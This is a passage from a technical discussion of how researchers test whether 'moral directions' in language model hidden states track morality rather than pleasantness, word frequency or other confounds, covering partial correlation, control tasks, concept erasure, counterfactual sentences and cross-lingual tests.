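The experiment also tested whether each direction worked on new material. Scores on the moral direction correlated significantly with people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios taken from earlier studies. One scenario describes pushing an amputee in front of a train. The grammar direction separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. Scores on the price direction correlated with the retail prices of new objects at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B.

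None of the moral, grammar and price directions tracked animal size, temperature or wetness. A pleasantness direction could also pass that check, and it would probably do well on the amputee scenario too. Grammar and price are more demanding controls than size, temperature and wetness because they are ways of being good, but they don't test for pleasantness.

### Overlap in the hidden states

The hidden states showed the same asymmetry as the ratings. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' scores on the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Scores on the moral direction depended on the act but not significantly on the errors. Scores on the grammar direction depended on both, and the act explained more of the variation than the errors did.

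Cho and colleagues report that grammatical errors had a significant effect on the moral direction in three of the nine models. The effect was largest in Mistral Small 24B, where errors accounted for about 30% as much variation as the morality of the act. Price had no significant effect in any model. These results come from the layer of each model with the strongest overlap, so they are close to a worst case.

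The evidence about the grammar direction is less reliable. For Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, the appendix gives two sets of statistics for the same layer, and they are inconsistent about whether errors affected this direction at all. In two embedding models, the direction clearly failed to measure grammar. Scores on it correlated with people's grammar ratings at only 0.14 in OpenAI's model and −0.09 in Google's, but with their moral ratings at 0.68 and 0.59.

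The price direction has a similar weakness. In layer 9 of Qwen2.5 7B, where the researchers measured the overlap, the act accounted for about 20 times as much variation in the scores as the object's price. The effect of price was not significant. One likely reason is that the direction comes from short names of objects, while the test sentences are about acts and mention the object only in passing. Many of these sentences also end with the act, and the last token's hidden state may contain little about an object mentioned much earlier.

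The correlation between moral and price scores also changes sign across layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rises to 0.37 in the early layers and falls to −0.80 in layer 17, and the other two main models show the same reversal. A shared idea of goodness would not easily explain why expensive objects fall on the same side as good deeds in one layer and with crimes in another.

Concentrated variance could explain the correlations between projections. If one component supplies 90% of the variance in each of two sets of scores, the scores will correlate at about 0.9 or −0.9, with the sign depending on whether the two directions point the same way along that component. The test sentences differ far more in what the person does than in anything else, so almost any direction might pick up some of that difference. Computing the same correlations for random directions would show how much overlap to expect by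 chance. The ratings don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of entanglement than the projections.

Brand names could also have explained the overlap, because luxury brands may appear in text more or less often than cheap ones. To test this, the researchers computed a new price direction using general descriptions, such as "famous painting" instead of a Banksy. The highest correlation with the moral scores rose in all three models tested, for example from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B. Brand names in the word list therefore did not create the overlap, although the test sentences still contained brands.

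The overlap is present before instruction tuning. Both the original and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed significant correlations. Cho and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is ordinary language, which uses "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

### Rarity as an explanation

Descriptions of crimes and ungrammatical sentences might both be rare, so a model that scored anything unusual low would give both low scores. The researchers tested this with perplexity in Qwen2.5 7B. Perplexity correlated at −0.59 with the grammar ratings but at only −0.15 with the moral ratings.

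A partial correlation measures how closely two ratings agree once the effect of a third quantity has been taken out of both. With the reported figures, and 0.48 for the correlation between moral and grammar ratings, the calculation is

(0.48 − 0.15 × 0.59) / √((1 − 0.15²)(1 − 0.59²)) = 0.39 / 0.80 = 0.49

Cho and colleagues report this value. Adjusting for perplexity therefore leaves the correlation as strong as before. The adjustment removes variation in the grammar ratings that has little to do with morality, which offsets the small part of the correlation that perplexity explains.

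They also wrote new versions of the sentences and kept a subset in which the garbled ones were no more surprising than the correct ones. The correlation was still 0.40. Given both tests, rarity is unlikely to explain the grammar result in this model. The researchers did not report the same tests for price or for the directions.

### Pleasantness as an explanation

Pleasantness is a more serious alternative explanation because it correlates so closely with morality in the original sentences. Cho and colleagues addressed this by first removing the moral content and then making pleasantness and morality conflict.

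The first test used 17 scenes in which nobody does anything right or wrong. The pleasant ones include a hot bath at the end of a cold day, and the unpleasant ones include a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. As before, each scene appeared with four levels of grammatical error or four priced objects. If the models were responding to pleasantness alone, their ratings of grammar and price should correlate with it as strongly as they had with morality. The table gives the correlations for five models, with dashes where the original grammar result was not significant.

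| Model | Grammar and pleasantness | Grammar and morality | Price and pleasantness | Price and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | – | 0.53 | 0.76 |

For grammar, pleasantness had a weaker effect than morality in all 11 models, with an average correlation of 0.18 versus 0.37. Only one of the 11 correlations with pleasantness was significant. Pleasantness may still make a small contribution, since its average correlation was above zero. A dead rat is also less terrible than an attack on a crowd, so more extreme scenes might have had a larger effect.

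For price, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of the 19 models. In three of them, including Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, this effect was stronger than that of morality, so the original price result could come largely from pleasantness. In Qwen2.5 72B it probably does not, because the correlation with pleasantness is only 0.11.

The second test used the sentences mentioned earlier that pair wrongs with pleasant clauses and good deeds with unpleasant ones. These sentences lowered the correlation between pleasantness and morality from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set, which is low enough for a statistical adjustment. By the regression formula given earlier, the remaining correlations multiply the variance of the estimated moral effect by only about 1.5 and 1.8.

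Cho and colleagues report this test for Qwen2.5 7B. The model's moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.38, and at 0.30 after adjustment for pleasantness. Its moral and price ratings correlated at 0.45, and at 0.46 after the same adjustment. All four correlations were significant.

The grammar figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of pleasantness. Holding pleasantness constant lowers the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and the grammar ratings from 0.38 to 0.30. If Qwen's moral ratings correlate with pleasantness at 0.57, as the reference ratings do, that drop implies a correlation of about 0.25 between pleasantness and the grammar ratings. Holding morality constant reduces this to about 0.04, so pleasantness adds almost nothing to morality as a predictor of the grammar ratings.

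The price figures are harder to reconcile with the first test. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed pleasantness at 0.85 when the scenes had no moral content, yet adjusting for pleasantness made no difference here. Perhaps the model responds to whichever kind of value stands out most in a sentence, so that a crime outweighs a pleasant clause beside it. The pleasantness ratings could also be inaccurate, in which case the adjustment would miss part of the effect of pleasantness.

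That second possibility matters because the reference ratings came from Claude Opus 4.8, not people. For the original sentences, Claude's ratings of morality, grammar and price agreed closely with human ratings and real prices (0.94 to 0.98), but there were no human ratings of pleasantness to compare. Claude's pleasantness and morality ratings had a correlation of 1.00, which is suspiciously high because the original sentences include running into a burning building and forgiving a brother's killer, which people would presumably call admirable but not pleasant. Human ratings of the new sentences would be a simple improvement.

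Cho and colleagues conclude that entanglement reflects moral value and not pleasantness in general. The evidence supports this well for grammar, but the conclusion is too broad for price, where it seems to hold for only some models.

Neither test used hidden states, so they don't show what the moral direction measures. A model could keep pleasantness out of its grammar ratings and still have a moral direction that separates a hot bath from a dead rat. The neutral scenes would be a good way to check this, because they should all score about the same on a purely moral direction.

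### Reversing the moral direction

The researchers also altered the models' hidden states to see whether the moral direction affects the ratings. At one layer at a time, and for every token, they replaced the hidden state x with

x − α(d · x)d

where d is the direction, scaled to length one. With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation, which sets the score on the direction to zero. With α = 2, a score of 4 becomes −4, so the hidden state of a good act moves to the position of an equally bad one. The researchers call this double ablation. They adopted it because single ablation did not reliably change the ratings that each direction was supposed to affect.

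Reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the agreement between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At some layers, it also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. The agreement between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results, but the effects varied by layer. Ratings of animal size and the other unrelated properties did not change consistently, so the intervention had not simply disrupted the models' ability to give ratings.

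Reversing a score does not remove it, although Cho and colleagues describe this as removing moral interference. Suppose a price rating equals price + 2 × morality, where price and morality are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The rating then correlates with price at 1/√5, or about 0.45. A complete reversal gives price − 2 × morality, which has the same correlation with price. The model would give higher ratings to objects near crimes, and its ratings would be no more accurate.

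The improvement is easier to explain if only part of the moral influence passes through the direction. If the direction carries half of it, reversing the direction makes that half cancel the other, leaving only price. The moral ratings are consistent with this. If the model relied on this direction alone, the reversal would have flipped its moral ratings, and their correlation with people's ratings would have been about −0.92 instead of 0.68. The direction therefore does affect the ratings, but much of the moral information seems to reach them by other routes. This could also be why single ablation had no reliable effect.

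It is also unclear which part of the moral direction is responsible for the improvement in price ratings. That result comes from Qwen2.5 7B, whose price ratings closely followed pleasantness in the neutral scenes. If its moral direction contains some pleasantness, reversing that part could account for some of the improvement. The researchers could test this by reversing the moral direction while the model rates the objects in the neutral scenes. If the direction is purely moral, reversing it should make little difference to the model's price rating for a clock on the wall of a room where somebody cannot sleep.

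## Statistical and counterfactual controls for a value direction

Morality and pleasantness are much more strongly correlated in ordinary lists of acts than in Cho and colleagues' rewritten sentences. A researcher with an ordinary list can still adjust the scores statistically, compare the direction with random ones, remove pleasantness from the representations or rewrite the texts. Some researchers also check whether a direction reappears in other languages. Each control rules out some confounds but not others.

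### Partial correlation

Partial correlation needs three numbers for each text: its score on the direction (s), a moral rating (m) and a pleasantness, or valence, rating (v). It estimates how closely the scores would follow the moral ratings among texts that are equally pleasant:

r(s, m | v) = (r_sm − r_sv × r_mv) / √((1 − r_sv²)(1 − r_mv²))

The partial correlation between the scores and the moral ratings, controlling for pleasantness, equals the correlation between the errors left after predicting each from pleasantness with a linear regression.

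Suppose the scores correlate at 0.78 with the moral ratings and 0.80 with the pleasantness ratings, and the two ratings correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation with morality is then

(0.78 − 0.80 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.81)) = 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23

Most of the original 0.78 therefore comes from variation that morality shares with pleasantness. The partial correlation with pleasantness, holding morality constant, is 0.36.

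These estimates are fragile because the numerator is a small difference between two large numbers. If the correlation with morality were 0.74 instead of 0.78, the partial correlation would drop from 0.23 to 0.08, and at 0.82 it would rise to 0.38. With 64 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.02 to 0.45.

Errors in the ratings are a worse problem because they bias the result one way. Suppose a direction tracks only pleasantness. Its scores correlate at 0.9 with the true pleasantness of the acts, which correlates at 0.9 with morality, so the scores correlate at 0.81 with morality. Controlling for true pleasantness correctly gives a partial correlation of 0. But if 20% of the variance in the pleasantness ratings is random error, both correlations with pleasantness shrink from 0.9 to about 0.80. The partial correlation with morality becomes (0.81 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65),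 or about 0.46, so the direction appears to track morality substantially even after the adjustment. With only 5% error, the partial correlation would still be 0.18.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, where error made up 60% of the variance, reduces it only to 0.33. In 10,000 runs of the simulation, the false association was statistically significant 92% of the time.

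Collecting more texts makes this mistake more likely, because in a large sample even a small leftover correlation is statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, the false positive rate is 25% when error makes up 20% of the variance in the measurements and 76% when it makes up 60%, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

Averaging over many raters reduces the error. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend structural equation models, which take the reliability of each measure into account. In a simple case, dividing a rating's correlations by the square root of its reliability has the same effect. In the example above, this raises the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.9 (0.80 / √0.8), and the partial correlation returns to 0. Neither remedy helps if people rated the wrong kind of pleasantness, such as their own feelings about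 a theft instead of the thief's enjoyment.

Partial correlation works better for word frequency, because researchers can count words almost without error.

### Random directions, shuffled labels and control tasks

A direction may match moral ratings by chance or because of the geometry of the space. To measure this, a researcher can score the same texts on many random directions and count how often one matches the ratings as well as the value direction does.

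How strongly random directions correlate with moral ratings depends on how concentrated the variance is. If one component holds 90% of the variance and correlates at 0.5 with the ratings, random directions will typically reach about 0.45, positive or negative. A value direction that reached 0.45 in this space would be unremarkable, though it would be impressive in a space where variance is evenly spread.

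A larger effect than a random baseline does not show which kind of value is involved. In each model, Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that strongly affected its moral answers. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But when the prompt contained the word "morally", the same heads accounted for an equal share of the effect on phrases about manners, prudence, taste and evidence.

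Shuffled labels are a baseline for supervised methods. The researcher assigns "right" and "wrong" to the texts at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. This is necessary because a linear probe with 768 coordinates can almost always separate 64 training texts perfectly, whatever their labels. Only accuracy on new texts is informative, and choosing the best of 32 layers inflates it.

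A probe may also memorise individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech from the vectors of the older model ELMo. Their control task assigns each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

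| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

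A control task for a moral probe would give each verb a random label and use that label in every phrase containing the verb. If the probe learned random labels, such as "right" for "steal" and "wrong" for "thank", almost as easily as the real ones, its success on familiar verbs in new phrases would be weak evidence of moral content. PCA uses no labels and so can't memorise them, so the equivalent control is to run it on a random set of items, such as the random verb lists that Schramowski and colleagues tried.

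*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for assigning each word a fixed random tag, which makes the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The same objection applies to "kill", whose moral value differs between "killing people" and "killing time". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a control task ranked probes misleadingly. A probe that worked by prompting the model got 74.48% of the random tags right, so it looked the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

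The main limitation of control tasks for value directions is that their random labels are unrelated to pleasantness. A probe that detected only pleasantness would do well on the real task and poorly on the control task, so it would have high selectivity.

A better control is to shuffle labels only among texts that share the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this to probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a model will succeed. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes were better at ranking successes above failures with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.28 in one model and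 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One control for a value direction is to shuffle the moral labels only among acts of similar pleasantness, or among words of similar frequency. This works only if some groups contain both right and wrong acts. If every pleasant act is right and every unpleasant one is wrong, each shuffle returns the original labels. Broad groups are also risky, because the right acts in a group may still be more pleasant than the wrong ones.

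### Erasing pleasantness from the representations

Concept erasure uses a pleasantness label for each text to alter the representations themselves, so that no linear probe can predict the label from them better than a constant guess. If a new probe can still decode morality from the altered representations, the moral information evidently did not depend entirely on what was removed.

An older method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for pleasantness, removes the probe's direction from every representation, and repeats until new probes fail. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that does this in one step. It relies on a theorem that linear probes fail exactly when every class has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output for a class depends only on the class average, so if the averages are equal, the best it can do is give every text the same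 answer. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the representations and W whitens them. P projects onto the whitened difference between the mean representations of the pleasant and unpleasant texts, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. This edit changes the representations the least, measured by mean squared distance, of any linear edit that makes the two means equal.

The number of directions removed matters because every deletion can damage other information. In the *LEACE* paper's experiment on erasing parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. LEACE also works with continuous ratings or log frequencies, as long as the probes are least-squares regressions.

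Random error in the ratings does less harm here than in a partial correlation. If the errors are unrelated to the texts, they don't change the direction along which the representations vary with pleasantness, so LEACE will find roughly the same direction in a large sample. Erasing it would completely remove a value direction that contained only pleasantness.

Erasing sentiment can also remove moral information. Suppose again that the first coordinate of a representation records how right an act is and the second records how pleasant it is. If all the acts lie at (2, 2) or (−2, −2), the averages for pleasant and unpleasant acts differ by (4, 4). Erasing this difference moves every act to the same point, which removes the moral information even though it had its own coordinate.

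A few mismatched acts help only partly. If half of the acts are right, and rightness and pleasantness disagree in 10% of cases, the averages for pleasant and unpleasant acts now differ by (3.2, 4), and erasure leaves only rightness − 0.8 × pleasantness.

| Kind of act | Share of list | Before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, pleasant | 45% | (2, 2) | 0.4 |
| Right, unpleasant | 5% | (2, −2) | 3.6 |
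| Wrong, pleasant | 5% | (−2, 2) | −3.6 |
| Wrong, unpleasant | 45% | (−2, −2) | −0.4 |

Right acts still score above wrong ones, but for the two common kinds the gap has shrunk from 4 to 0.8, which a little noise could hide. So a probe's failure to decode morality after erasure is weak evidence that the original direction was only affective.

The table also shows that some information about pleasantness remains. Pleasant and unpleasant acts both average 0, so a probe for pleasantness fails on the list as a whole. But among the right acts, the unpleasant ones score 3.6 and the pleasant ones 0.4. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two yes-or-no properties are associated, erasing one across the whole population must either eliminate the linear signal for the other or leave the erased property detectable within at least one of the other's classes.

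One test of this used chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE had erased chest tubes from the image embeddings, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looked successful because the embeddings predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would.

He and colleagues propose a variant that equalizes the averages within each class. For acts, it would compare pleasant right acts with unpleasant right ones, and pleasant wrong acts with unpleasant wrong ones. In the table, both comparisons give a difference of (0, 4), so the method would remove only pleasantness and leave right and wrong acts at 2 and −2. The method needs a reasonable number of unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs, which most lists lack.

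Another weakness of INLP is that it removes whatever its probes use. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated property even when it could classify every text correctly without it. For example, if the first coordinate represents moral value, the second represents pleasantness, and acts lie at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), a pleasantness probe that uses only the second coordinate leaves each act 2 units from its decision boundary. Tilting the probe to the diagonal increases this distance to about 2.8. Training that favours a wide margin will therefore tilt the probe, and INLP will remove part of the moral coordinate too. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as that task became more correlated with the unwanted concept, until the main-task classifier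 performed at chance.

Erasure can do much less damage when the association is weaker. When *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy in predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

If a probe can still predict morality after erasure, it may be using pleasantness information that the erasure missed. A model may represent several kinds of pleasantness, such as bodily comfort and friendly company, along different directions. Erasing one overall rating removes their sum but keeps the difference between them. Wrong acts probably involve unfriendly company more often than bodily discomfort, so a probe could use that difference to predict morality. Erasing several specific ratings would reduce this problem but would also raise the risk of deleting moral information. LEACE also doesn't prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the erased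 ratings.

Deleting any direction may damage the model, so erasure needs a random baseline too. In LLaMA-7B, removing random directions from every layer left the prediction loss unchanged at 0.69 bits per byte, while using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information raised it to 1.73.

### Rewriting the texts

Counterfactual texts avoid many of these statistical problems because the researcher changes one property of a text, keeps the others as constant as possible, and compares the scores. Here is a small set of such texts, with the score each hypothesis predicts. "Word associations" is the hypothesis that the direction adds up how favourable the individual words are, without combining them into a meaning.

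| | Sentence | Moral value | Pleasantness | Word associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guard hurt the kidnapper to protect the child. | High | Low | Middle |
| 2 | The guard hurt the child to protect the kidnapper. | Low | Low | Middle |
| 3 | He took a lovely holiday with the money his friends had given to him. | Middle | High | High |
| 4 | He took a lovely holiday with the money his friends had given to charity. | Low | High | High |
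| 5 | The doctor truthfully told her that the tumour was benign. | High | High | High |
| 6 | The doctor truthfully told her that the tumour was malignant. | High | Low | Low |
| 7 | The clerk took the bribe. | Low | High | Low |
| 8 | The clerk did not take the bribe. | High | Middle | Low |
| 9 | The clerk turned the bribe down. | High | Middle | Low |

The guard and holiday sentences change the moral status of the act but keep the emotional tone the same. In the holiday pair, the sentence describing the wrong act contains the more favourable word, "charity". The doctor is equally honest in both tumour sentences, so only pleasantness changes. The clerk sentences test negation and paraphrase. Sentences 7 and 8 will score nearly the same on a direction that is insensitive to "not". A direction that depends on exact wording, as some ethics probes do, may separate 8 from 9.

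A direction for word frequency would score the two guard sentences the same, because they contain identical words. It would also score the two tumour sentences about the same, and the three clerk sentences about the same, since "bribe" is the only uncommon word in each clerk sentence. But it would score sentence 3 above sentence 4, as a moral direction would, because "him" is far more common than "charity", so the holiday pair can't rule out frequency. Sentence 2 is also more surprising than sentence 1, so a direction for perplexity could separate the guard pair as a moral direction would.

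The set can also measure how a direction blends rightness and pleasantness. Suppose the direction's score is a × rightness + b × pleasantness, where both properties range from −1 to 1. The difference between the guard sentences is then 2a, and the difference between the tumour sentences is 2b. If the first difference is 1.8 and the second is 0.6, the direction gives rightness three times as much weight as pleasantness. One pair of each kind is far too few for a reliable estimate, because the words also differ in incidental ways.

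People should rate the sentences before anyone runs them through a model, since intuitions about the categories can be wrong. Some readers may find the attack on the child much more unpleasant than the attack on the kidnapper, which would weaken the guard pair. Some may think a bribe makes the clerk anxious rather than pleased.

Liga and colleagues had their 242 pairs of phrases rated by five annotators who didn't know the intended categories. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and which type of standard applied. On a scale from 0 to 3, the remaining moral pairs averaged 2.8 for moral relevance, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. The two versions of each pair also have the same number of tokens in every model.

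They then added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is judged. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads that affect moral answers accounted for the same share of the effect for these events as for breaches of manners or prudence. When the prompt contained the word, the share for events was somewhat lower. These heads evidently respond to what is good or bad for people as well as to conduct. The comparison with random heads could not have shown this.

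### Moving a direction to other languages

If a direction found in English also works in Chinese, it probably doesn't depend on English spelling or on a quirk of one training corpus. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues tested this in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) by machine-translating the verbs and questions behind MoralDirection into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They used a separate model for each language, as well as XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages. They compared the scores in every language with the answers Schramowski and colleagues had collected.

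| Representations | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, averaged tokens | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, averaged tokens | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Separate models, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

After sentence training with the Sentence-BERT procedure, the English model's correlation rose from −0.13 to 0.86, which is strong evidence that this training helps make the moral ordering prominent. The untrained models may still have contained moral information, because the largest source of variation in their averaged token vectors could easily have been something else.

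After sentence training, the scores from the separate models correlated at 0.86 to 0.92 across languages. These figures could reflect either a shared moral dimension or a shared pleasantness dimension. Suppose the scores in every language correlate at 0.95 with pleasantness and otherwise vary independently. Any two languages will then correlate at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If pleasantness correlates at 0.9 with people's moral answers, each language's scores will correlate at about 0.86 with those answers. Translation doesn't remove this confound, because immoral acts such as murder are also unpleasant in all five languages.

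Word frequency can also carry over in translation, since common words often have common translations. Training can make scores agree across languages too. In another version of XLM-R, trained to give translations similar vectors, the correlations between languages ranged from 0.96 to 0.98. That is higher than any model's correlation with people's answers, and Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that the training had removed differences between the languages.

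Film subtitles were a harder test. The researchers inspected the translated lines whose scores differed most between languages or models, and found many errors that seemed to come from single words. The English version of "Traitors like you!" scored 0.72 in XLM-R, probably because "like you" is usually friendly, while the German version scored −0.39. The German phrase "Pures Gift" means "pure poison" but scored 0.65, apparently because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. Lines containing the Czech word for "crowbar" scored very high for no obvious reason. "They're dying to meet you" scored −0.31, although it describes neither death nor wrongdoing.

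The models also handled negation poorly, so the researchers removed words such as "not" from items in a moral values questionnaire and reversed the scores. Even "It is better to do good than to do bad" received scores ranging from −0.55 to slightly positive. A direction could therefore produce high correlations on short questions and still depend heavily on word associations.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *The Straight and Narrow*, using Llama 3.1 in English and Chinese. The samples follow Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Gemini 3 Pro wrote short contexts, each with a virtuous and a vicious ending, giving 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese samples. A probe that chose among all ten combinations of foundation and polarity was right 65.6% of the time in English and about 63% in Chinese. Knowing only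 whether a sentence was positive or negative would give 20%, so the probe also picked up information about the foundations, though much of that could come from their typical keywords.

Hu and colleagues then trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in one language and tested it in the other. Accuracy from English to Chinese minus accuracy from Chinese to English was about −0.28 for care and −0.29 for disloyalty, so those probes transferred better from Chinese. The difference was 0.30 for respect for the sacred, where English probes transferred better. Hu and colleagues attribute these gaps to cultural differences, such as the breadth of the Confucian idea of benevolence. The datasets could also be responsible, because they come from different dictionaries and the Chinese dataset is 2.6 times as large. Size can't be the whole explanation, since some categories transfer better from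 English.

A difference near zero can mean that transfer works well in both directions or poorly in both. Violations of sanctity transferred well both ways, while unfairness, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly.

None of these tests controls for pleasantness or sentiment. In one pair, the virtuous ending mentions "genuine compassion" and the vicious one "total indifference". Each yes-or-no probe learned to separate one category, such as disloyalty, from the other nine, five of which are virtues. If half of the test sentences were about disloyalty, a probe that detected only negative sentiment would be right about 78% of the time. In their appendix, Hu and colleagues partly attribute good transfer to shared sentiment, for example when Chinese idioms for a traitor carry "clear, transferable negative sentiment".

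A stronger test would be to fit a direction on English texts and apply it to Chinese versions of sentences about unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs. A pleasantness direction would make the same mistakes in both languages on sentences like the tumour and holiday pairs.

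## Whether moral representations have more structure than good versus bad

Most controls test one direction at a time to see what it tracks. Another approach is to extract several moral directions, such as one each for cruelty, cheating and betrayal, and compare them. If a model represented only how unpleasant these acts are, the three directions would be the same apart from noise. Clearly different directions would therefore rule out that explanation.

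It would not rule out much else, because different topics also produce different directions. Suppose a researcher finds directions for illness, bankruptcy and bad weather by contrasting each with neutral sentences. All three would contain unpleasantness, and each would also contain its own topic. We can write each direction as

direction = √c × shared part + √(1 − c) × specific part

where every part has length one and all the parts are at right angles to each other. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of c. If c is 0.25, the shared part has a weight of 0.5 and the specific part 0.87. Directions for cruelty, cheating and betrayal could have the same similarities if they consisted of unpleasantness plus the vocabulary of violence, money and friendship. The angles alone don't reveal what the parts contain.

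### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson made this kind of comparison in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026). The paper covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which was added to Moral Foundations Theory later. It uses models from OLMo, a family of open models by the research institute Ai2. The main one, OLMo-2 1B, has 16 layers, and its representations have 2,048 coordinates.

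Each foundation has 40 minimal pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from handwritten examples. Each pair has a morally loaded sentence, such as "She betrayed the woman", and a neutral one, such as "She greeted the woman". For each foundation and layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states over each sentence, trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs, and used the probe's weights as the direction.

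These directions run from neutral to morally loaded text, so they are not value directions. For example, a direction that separates betrayal from greeting might not separate it from loyalty.

The probes were almost perfectly accurate, though each test set had only 16 sentences. In layer 7, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, ranging from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The formula above gives the shared part a weight of about 0.51. The averages were similar in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model (0.19 to 0.24, depending on the layer) and in one that sends each token through only some of its parts (0.22 to 0.29).

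The true directions may be more alike than this, because estimation errors lower the measured similarity. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with the originals in layers 6 to 15. If the originals are about that close to the true directions, and their errors are independent, the true similarity is roughly 0.26 / 0.82², or 0.39. The measured similarity also depends on the method used to find the directions. In the first layer, it averaged 0.41 with difference in means and 0.22 with probes.

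A third method, PCA on the differences within pairs, mostly failed. Its first component explained only 8 to 11% of the variance and was a poor classifier. Reblitz-Richardson blames the small number of pairs. Another possible cause is the centring problem described earlier, because every difference runs from the neutral sentence to the moral one.

The specific parts of the directions may also come largely from single words. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, reports that a classifier given only the words in a sentence, without their order, can tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones 86% of the time. Six lists of words such as "betrayed" and "cheated" could produce six different directions even if the model had no concept of loyalty or fairness beyond those words.

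### What the shared part might be

To test whether the overlap of 0.26 is special to morality, Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the average overlap of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). The moral directions overlap about 20 times as much, although the probes for all six non-moral concepts also reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer.

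This is good evidence that the overlap does not come from anisotropy or the probing method, because either would have affected both sets of directions, but it is much weaker evidence that the shared part is moral. Tense, number and formality are largely unrelated, so there is no reason to expect their directions to overlap, whereas the six moral foundations all involve conduct that people have strong feelings about. A fairer comparison would be six kinds of non-moral misfortune, such as illness, bad weather and loneliness. If their directions also had an average similarity of about 0.26, unpleasantness could account for the whole overlap.

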